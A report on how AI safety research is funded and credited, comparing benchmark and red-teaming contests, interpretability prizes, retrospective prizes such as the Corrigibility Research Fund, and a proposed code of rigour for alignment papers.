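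The prizes covered very different shares of the cost. Cybench has 27 authors, so an equal split would have given each about $1,850. Igor Ivanov built BioLP-bench alone and won $20,000. The money could have made a real difference to Ivanov but is unlikely to be the main reason 27 people built Cybench.

Cybench also has the clearest evidence of use. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* says that Anthropic and the US and British government institutes for AI safety were already using it to evaluate advanced models around the time of the award, in spring 2025. This doesn't show that they still rely on it. By 2026, models could succeed on nearly all of the British institute's own longest cybersecurity tasks, so Cybench's 40 exercises probably no longer distinguish between the best models.

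SafeBench generally required entrants to publish their code and data. Published questions can leak into training data, so this rule may have shortened the time the winning benchmarks stay useful. A future contest could ask entrants to keep some questions private.

### Breaking and inspecting models

An attack on an AI agent is unusually easy to judge, because the agent either does the forbidden thing or doesn't. In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute invited the public to attack 22 anonymous models. In a month, participants made 1.8 million attempts to elicit 44 harmful behaviours and succeeded about 62,000 times. The organisers awarded $171,800, or less than $3 per success.

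Roughly 3.4% of attempts in the contest worked. The contest was a good way to collect attacks that developers could then defend against, but its success rate doesn't measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

Amazon organised a contest between attackers and defenders of AI coding assistants. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) explains that existing tests of these assistants usually send only one message, while real programmers have longer conversations. Amazon chose and funded ten university teams. Some built secure coding assistants and others built automated systems to attack them, so each defence faced opponents who were trying to win. AIC FEE CTU's *CTU's team AlquistCoder places second in Amazon Nova AI Challenge finals* reports that the Czech team won $100,000 for second place among the defenders.

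Contests in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, have had more trouble finding a criterion. One solution is to plant a flaw in a model and ask people to find it. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes a $4,000 prize, open until March 2024, for setting a new record at helping people identify trojans, which are flaws deliberately hidden in an image classifier. Four teams entered successfully and one set a record. Yet *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reports that it is still hard to help people diagnose trojans reliably. A winning entry has to beat the previous record, but it can still be far from a usable tool.

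Even a prize with a clear target can require judgement when someone submits an unexpected solution. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes a contest to work out the hidden rule behind the labels a model had learned. For one challenge, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn explained how the model worked without recovering the rule, and argued that nobody could feasibly recover it from the model. This may have been the better answer, but a prize that strictly required the rule would have paid nothing for it. The organiser accepted it as a solution, and he and a colleague donated $1,500 to charity at the winners' request.

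More recent contests have offered larger sums or more computing power. The AI company Martian announced $1 million in grants and prizes for interpretability, with an emphasis on models that write code and a deadline of February 2026. It planned to award the money according to how much progress a paper could make on questions such as whether methods are useful, complete and able to work on large models. Martian said that interpretability lacks shared benchmarks, so the judges had to decide what counted as progress without them.

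Entrants in the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* must detect whether a model from a mathematics competition solves a given problem robustly or relies on a misleading pattern. The organisers score the methods automatically and rank them by accuracy on a held-out test set. They offer computing power to entrants who send in a one-page proposal, so people without their own hardware can compete. The final deadline is 25 October 2026, and a workshop is set for 11 December.

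A high score in this contest would support only a limited claim. The organisers label a model "robust" if it passes their checks, so a model with a flaw the checks missed would be mislabelled. The practice data also include every type of model in the test set, so the contest can't show whether a winning method works on unfamiliar types.

### Prizes offered and prizes paid

The four largest open research contests paid very different amounts per entry:

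| Contest | Entries | Total paid | Average per entry | Largest prize offered | Largest prize paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 197 | $274,000 | $1,390 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | About $66,000 | About $560 | $100,000 | $16,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 | $55,000 | About $560 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| SafeBench | Nearly 100 | $250,000 | Over $2,500 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

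In the first three contests, the judges reserved the top prize for work that met a high standard, and no entry met it. SafeBench promised eight prizes of fixed sizes and paid all of them. A fixed standard makes a top prize more informative, because the judges can withhold it from a weak field. But it also makes the reward harder to predict. Someone who decided whether to enter the Inverse Scaling Prize based on the advertised $250,000 would have badly overestimated the reward.

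Sponsors could reduce this problem by guaranteeing a minimum total payout. They could also publish, in advance, examples of work that would and would not win, as the Alignment Research Center did with its counterexamples.

### When to use a prize, a contest or a grant

A prize may look cheaper than a grant because the sponsor pays only for success. Suppose ten teams could each attempt a problem at a cost of $30,000, and each has an independent 10% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

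1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Grants to all ten teams would cost $300,000. If only one team can win, a prize would have to be about $460,000 to cover the teams' costs on average. The sponsor would pay it 65% of the time, so the expected cost would again be $300,000.

The prize moves the risk from the sponsor to the teams. It can be smaller if teams also compete for prestige or overestimate their chances. It has to be larger if teams can't afford to lose $30,000, as most students and many small research groups can't. Its main advantage is that the sponsor doesn't need to know which teams are good. A sponsor who could identify a team with a 50% chance of success would do much better to give that team a $30,000 grant.

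A target prize suits a safety problem if outsiders can check the result and meeting the target requires useful work. Breaking a safeguard or finding a planted flaw meets these conditions fairly well. Building a safeguard is harder to reward this way, because a defence that survives a month of attacks may fail in the next. A sponsor could hold back part of the money until the defence has survived public attack for longer. The sponsor also needs to be sure that meeting the target is worth the prize money, as Netflix found.

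A judged contest is more suitable for a problem that nobody can yet define precisely, provided that people can make a useful attempt with few resources and experts can recognise a good one. The panel should include people from outside the sponsor's circle, give reasons for its decisions, and have rules about conflicts of interest. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* says that Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 for his proposals if he hadn't been on the center's board.

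A judged contest is a poor choice when experts are likely to make the same mistake. More entries would then give the judges more chances to pick a persuasive wrong answer, and the prize would make that answer more influential.

Grants are better than prizes for research that takes years or needs staff and expensive computers. They can also pay for careful work that few contests would reward because it ends in a negative result, such as the finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023, awards grants for safety research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at over $10 million, about 15 times what the four contests in the table paid in total.

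Grant funders have to choose people before seeing their results, so unknown researchers may struggle to get grants. Funders could use a small open contest to find promising people, then give them grants for longer projects.

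## Credit given after the work is done

A grant funder has to guess whether the research will succeed. A retrospective prize avoids this by rewarding work that already exists, usually without an application. A judge looks through what people have produced, chooses the best work and pays the authors.

### How a later reward can pay for work now

The idea grew out of attempts to fund public goods such as free software, which benefit people whether or not they pay. In 2015, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace experimented with buying "certificates of impact" from people who had already done something useful. In 2021, the developers of Optimism, a network built on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, worked with Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin on a proposal for regular funding of this kind. They argued that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful.

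If researchers expect such rewards, a retrospective prize can also encourage work that nobody has started. For someone who cares only about the money, a project is worthwhile if it costs less than

chance of winning × chance that the prize still exists × size of the prize

Suppose a project would take $20,000 worth of a researcher's time and have a 20% chance of winning a prize. A $100,000 prize would cover the cost on average if the researcher were sure it would still exist when the work was done. If the researcher thought there was only a 70% chance of that, the prize would have to be about $143,000. A small or irregular prize may therefore only reward work that people would have done anyway.

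Many researchers also can't wait a year to be paid. An investor could cover their costs in exchange for any prize they win. Ten projects like the one above would cost $200,000 and win an average of two $100,000 prizes, so the investor would break even. Somebody still has to predict which projects will succeed, but now it's the investor, which may be an improvement because the investor loses money by guessing badly.

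Safety research is also harder to judge in hindsight than free software. A judge can count how many people use a program, but the main benefit of safety research is harm that doesn't happen. After a year, a judge may know whether a proof is correct or whether other teams have repeated an experiment, but still have little idea whether the work has made a dangerous AI system less likely.

Some people, including critics of the AI Alignment Prize, object to paying for a paper that its authors would have finished anyway. But rewarding only the work that a prize caused is hard, because researchers can easily claim they would otherwise have done something else. It is simpler to reward quality and hope that the prize affects what people do next year.

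### The Corrigibility Research Fund

The Corrigibility Research Fund began in 2026 with money from Peter McCluskey, a long-time donor to alignment research. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to help people stay in control of it, for example by pointing out its own flaws and letting them change it or shut it down. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, hosts the fund and has final approval of every payment.

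The fund gave $27,000 in prizes in July and $48,000 in September, $8,000 more than planned. It planned at least another $60,000 for mid-December. Researchers don't have to apply. The fund's manager watches LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and preprint servers, and anyone can email a suggestion.

All of these prizes are for research done in 2026. Because the fund was so new, its July prizes can hardly have prompted the work they rewarded. The later rounds had a better chance of prompting new work. The same work can win more than once, including in future years, which helps when a result turns out to matter more than people first thought. But the fund has not guaranteed that it will exist in 2027, and researchers planning long projects have to allow for that.

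The manager is the only judge. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and won't give money to himself, his family or anyone currently at the institute. This rule prevents the most obvious favouritism, but it also excludes an organisation whose researchers did much of the early work on corrigibility.

The fund deliberately passed over established figures. That makes sense if the aim is to bring new people into the subject, since a few thousand dollars is less likely to change the plans of someone with a secure career. But it also means that employers and other funders can't treat the list of winners as a list of the year's best work on corrigibility.

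The fund also reserved money for a critic. It had said from the start that it wanted research on the dangers of corrigibility, such as the risk that an obedient AI would strengthen a dictatorship. One critic goes further, thinking that public work on the subject does more harm than good because nobody has a reliable way to restrain the people who would control such an AI. Paying for criticism is a good way to offset the bias of a single judge, but a judge who has spent years on a subject is still unlikely to decide that it deserves no money.

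### Judging proposals and judging results

About half of the fund's money was for ordinary grants, so its first grant round gives some idea of how hard it is to judge research in advance. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* reports more than 100 applications for about $2.5 million in total. Eight applicants received a total of $132,000, an average of $16,500 each.

The manager rated each application as very promising, promising or not promising. He then asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to rate 93 of them separately, using a draft of his guidelines. His ratings and the model's matched 73% of the time.

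This is less impressive than it sounds, because both of them rejected about three-quarters of the applications. If they had given out their ratings at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed about 61% of the time. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here κ is (0.73 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61), or about 0.3. The manager noted that answering "Not Promising" every time would have matched his judgments more often than Claude's answers did.

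After reviewing the disagreements, he changed his mind and agreed with Claude on about 13% of the applications. In roughly two-thirds of those cases, he had been too generous. Claude was not an independent judge, since it had his guidelines and could sometimes see his emails to the applicant. His changes of mind still suggest that one person's first impression is an unreliable basis for a grant.

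The manager has been open about the weaknesses of his method. It was his first time making grants. He found an applicant's record more informative than the application, but relying on records sends money to people who are already well known. Publishing his views made it easier for applicants to repeat them back to him. He also marked down applications that an AI had obviously written, and regretted that this might shut out brilliant outsiders who didn't know how to write a convincing application.

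Retrospective prizes avoid some of these problems because the judge can read the research instead of a proposal. But somebody still has to notice a paper on a little-known website, and researchers can tailor a paper to a judge's published views as easily as they can tailor an application.

The fund could test whether finished work is easier to judge than proposals. Two judges could separately rate a set of proposals and, a year later, rate the research that came out of them. If the case for retrospective prizes is right, the judges' agreement, measured by κ, should be noticeably higher the second time. Low agreement would be a good reason to add more judges. Even judges who agree could be wrong, though, because they might share mistaken assumptions.

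### Citations, awards and votes

Researchers get most of their credit without any such fund. Other authors cite their papers, conferences give awards to a few of them, and forum users vote on their posts:

| Source of credit | Who judges | When | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citations | Authors of later papers | Over several years | Dead ends that people avoided, and who did what |
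| Best-paper awards | A conference committee | Around publication | Flaws and uses that appear later |
| LessWrong annual review | Users of the forum | One to two years later | Work that nobody posted there |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | One manager | Usually within the year | Other topics, and work by the manager's colleagues |

A best-paper award comes early enough to help a young researcher get a job, but the committee usually has to decide before other teams have had time to repeat the work or try to break it. For example, Athalye and colleagues re-tested a set of image defences and broke many of them, so a committee choosing the best of those papers could easily have picked one whose defence was broken. Test-of-time awards avoid this problem by waiting a decade.

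Citations take longer to accumulate and reflect the judgment of many more people, but they don't separate approval from criticism. A paper that proposes a bad defence gains a citation from each paper that breaks it. A benchmark also gains citations when developers report their scores on it, whether or not it measures what its name suggests.

The LessWrong review is a compromise between a quick award and a test-of-time award. According to an automatic comment under a post by Orpheus16, the forum runs the review every year to find the posts that have best stood the test of time, and features the top fifty or so. Orpheus16's post, which announced the winners of AI Alignment Awards in July 2023, became eligible only at the end of 2024. The wait for posts from 2023 ranged from about one year for those published in December to nearly two for those published in January.

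Users also write reviews of the older posts, and these can be more useful than the vote because they can separate a post's strengths from its weaknesses. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* quotes a review of a post about what AI researchers could do with a trillion times as much computing power. The reviewer credited the post with asking an important question, but complained that it didn't explain how the extra computing power would produce the abilities it described.

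The forum has paid small prizes for such reviews. In one round, eight people received $100 or $200 each, and five of them had reviewed their own posts. One of the five was Lee Sharkey, who reviewed his post on sparse autoencoders. Paying people to reassess their own work is an unusual and rather good idea, because they often know its weaknesses better than anyone else and rarely have a reason to publish them.

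The comment under Orpheus16's post also raises the possibility of prediction markets in which people bet on which posts the review will choose. If a new post had a 60% chance of reaching the top fifty, its author would get some provisional credit immediately. But the traders would be predicting what forum users will like, so if those users share a blind spot, the market's prices will reflect it.

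### Work that earns little credit

Negative results are useful mainly because they save other people time. If five teams would each have spent two months on an idea that doesn't work, a team that has already tried it could save them up to ten months of work in total by spending two weeks writing up the failure. The five teams would then probably work on something else and never cite the write-up, so its citation count would barely reflect its value. A prize judge could find such work by asking researchers which results led them to drop a project.

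A negative result is much easier to credit when it overturns a widely held belief. Athalye and colleagues' paper on broken defences won a best-paper award at the conference where it appeared. A careful replication that confirms an earlier result is unlikely to win such an award, although a developer who wants to use the result needs to know that it holds up.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for signs of independent checking in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that do is 0% to 27.8%. Navaie considers this enough to show that such checking can't be common.

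That conclusion is too strong. A paper can rarely cite a replication of its own main result, because other teams usually attempt one only after the paper is out. A better test would be to search the later literature for attempts to replicate each paper. The sample is also tiny, and Navaie coded it alone. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way.

Work inside companies is even harder to credit. A safety team might find a serious flaw before release and fix it without telling anyone outside. The company can promote the team's members, but outsiders have no paper to cite or post to vote on, and they can't check the company's claim that the work was important. Companies sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, since describing the flaw could help an attacker.

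Navaie suggests that researchers could release their evidence in full, release it with the dangerous parts removed, show it only to vetted outsiders, or delay its release until the danger has passed. Whenever they held something back, they would publish a note saying what kind of material it was and when they would reconsider releasing it. The proposal is meant to make claims easier to check, but it would also help with credit, because a vetted outsider who had seen the evidence could confirm that a team had done something valuable without revealing how.

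Dividing credit within a large team is a different problem. The hacking benchmark Cybench has 27 authors. If a paper like that had 270 citations, each author could list all 270, or only an equal share of 10. A researcher whose solo paper had 50 citations would look much less influential than each of the 27 by the first method and much more influential by the second. Neither method shows who had the main idea or who spent three months fixing the software. A short statement of who did what would be more informative, and a prize committee could require one before dividing the money.

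### A code for safety research

Navaie thinks research rewards also distort what people study. Researchers gain from producing novel work and publishing quickly, and most results in AI are improvements in average performance. Work on rare failures needs far more testing and may produce nothing that looks new. Researchers therefore get too little credit for work on rare but severe risks.

This is plausible, though Navaie mostly argues for it instead of measuring it. In the pilot sample, four of the ten papers reported worst-case or adversarial results, all of them on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) or robustness, where such tests are the purpose of the work. The other six papers, on interpretability or training with human feedback, reported none. This fits the claim, but it could also just reflect the different questions studied in these areas.

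As a remedy, Navaie proposes a code of eight principles. A reviewer gives a paper 0, 1 or 2 points for each, where 2 means that it fully meets the standard. The last column averages Navaie's scores for eight influential alignment papers:

| Principle | What earns full marks | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Releasing enough material for others to examine the work, or explaining what is withheld | 0.63 |
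| Full reporting | Including failures, funding, conflicts of interest and a way to correct errors | 0.00 |
| Proportionate claims | Clear measures and comparisons, with a suitable test of robustness | 1.00 |
| Independent verification | A check by a separate team, or evidence that outsiders have used the released material to test the claim | 0.63 |
| Care of materials | Stable, versioned releases with someone responsible for them | 0.38 |
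| Red-teaming | Systematic attacks, with successes and failures reported | 0.50 |
| Accounting for uncertainty | A structured list of assumptions and possible failures, and a statement of the remaining risk | 0.00 |
| Relevance to decisions | Explaining what the result does and doesn't imply, and when people can rely on it | 1.00 |

Navaie's own scores support only half of the conclusion that the papers scored near zero on both independent verification and accounting for uncertainty. Every paper scored zero on accounting for uncertainty, and also on full reporting. But the papers did as well on verification as on transparency, and better than on red-teaming.

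A second person scored three of the eight papers and agreed with the first on about 20 of 24 scores. The weighted κ, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.79. This is promising, but three papers are far too few to establish that reviewers will usually agree. The code also needs tidying. In one place the eighth principle is to use devil's advocates and label speculation clearly, but under the scoring rules it depends on whether the paper helps decision-makers, and a paper could easily do one without the other.

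### What the extra rigour would cost

Applying all eight principles to every early idea would be a heavy burden, so Navaie asks for more evidence as the stakes rise:

| Type of claim | Minimum requirements |
| --- | --- |
| Early idea | Label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest |
| Experimental result that guides research | Plan the analysis in advance, report every result and give others what they need to repeat the work |
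| Claim that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures | Obtain an independent replication or hostile test, publish a red-team report and audit the uncertainty |
| Claim that justifies a release or a policy | Follow all eight principles, apart from documented exceptions for dangerous information |

This arrangement is sensible, and it would add less work for a young field than one might expect from the full list. Someone writing a philosophical essay on corrigibility would need perhaps an extra day to meet the requirements. They are harder to meet for a small group that claims to have made models less deceptive, because it must find another team willing to attack the result.

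Navaie lists kinds of cost, such as documentation and outside checks, but doesn't estimate their size. One suggestion is that funders reserve 5% to 10% of their safety budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. For the Corrigibility Research Fund's first grant round, that would have been $6,600 to $13,200, less than one average grant. A small fund could pay for at most one modest replication per round, so larger funders would have to pay for most of the checking.

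Not every result is worth checking at that price. Suppose a replication costs $15,000, the original result has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the replication would catch the mistake 80% of the time. The replication then has a 24% chance of catching a mistake, so it is worth paying for if other people are about to spend more than $62,500 ($15,000 ÷ 0.24) on work that assumes the result is right. Few early papers would meet that test, but a result that a company plans to cite when it releases a model would meet it easily, because a mistake could do enormous harm.

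Strict requirements could also favour rich organisations. A large company can assign staff to documentation and hire outside testers, while a student with a $16,500 grant can't. If conferences made the code compulsory, as Navaie suggests they could for the most serious claims, they would need to help smaller groups find and pay for independent checks. But if it stayed voluntary, a company that adopted the code alone would bear costs that its competitors avoided.

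Researchers might also avoid the extra work by labelling a serious claim as an early idea. Navaie proposes choosing some claims for independent checking by lottery and thinks this would prevent such relabelling. But the lottery covers only the two most serious types of claim, so a claim with the milder label would never enter it. Someone other than the author has to decide each claim's type.

Nobody has yet tested whether papers that follow the code are more reliable. Navaie acknowledges this and proposes comparing high-scoring papers with similar low-scoring ones, then running a trial with a conference, funder or laboratory. Until then, funders could start with retrospective prizes for replications. Once other researchers or companies had begun to rely on a result, funders would announce that they would pay for good attempts to check it, whether or not those attempts confirmed it.
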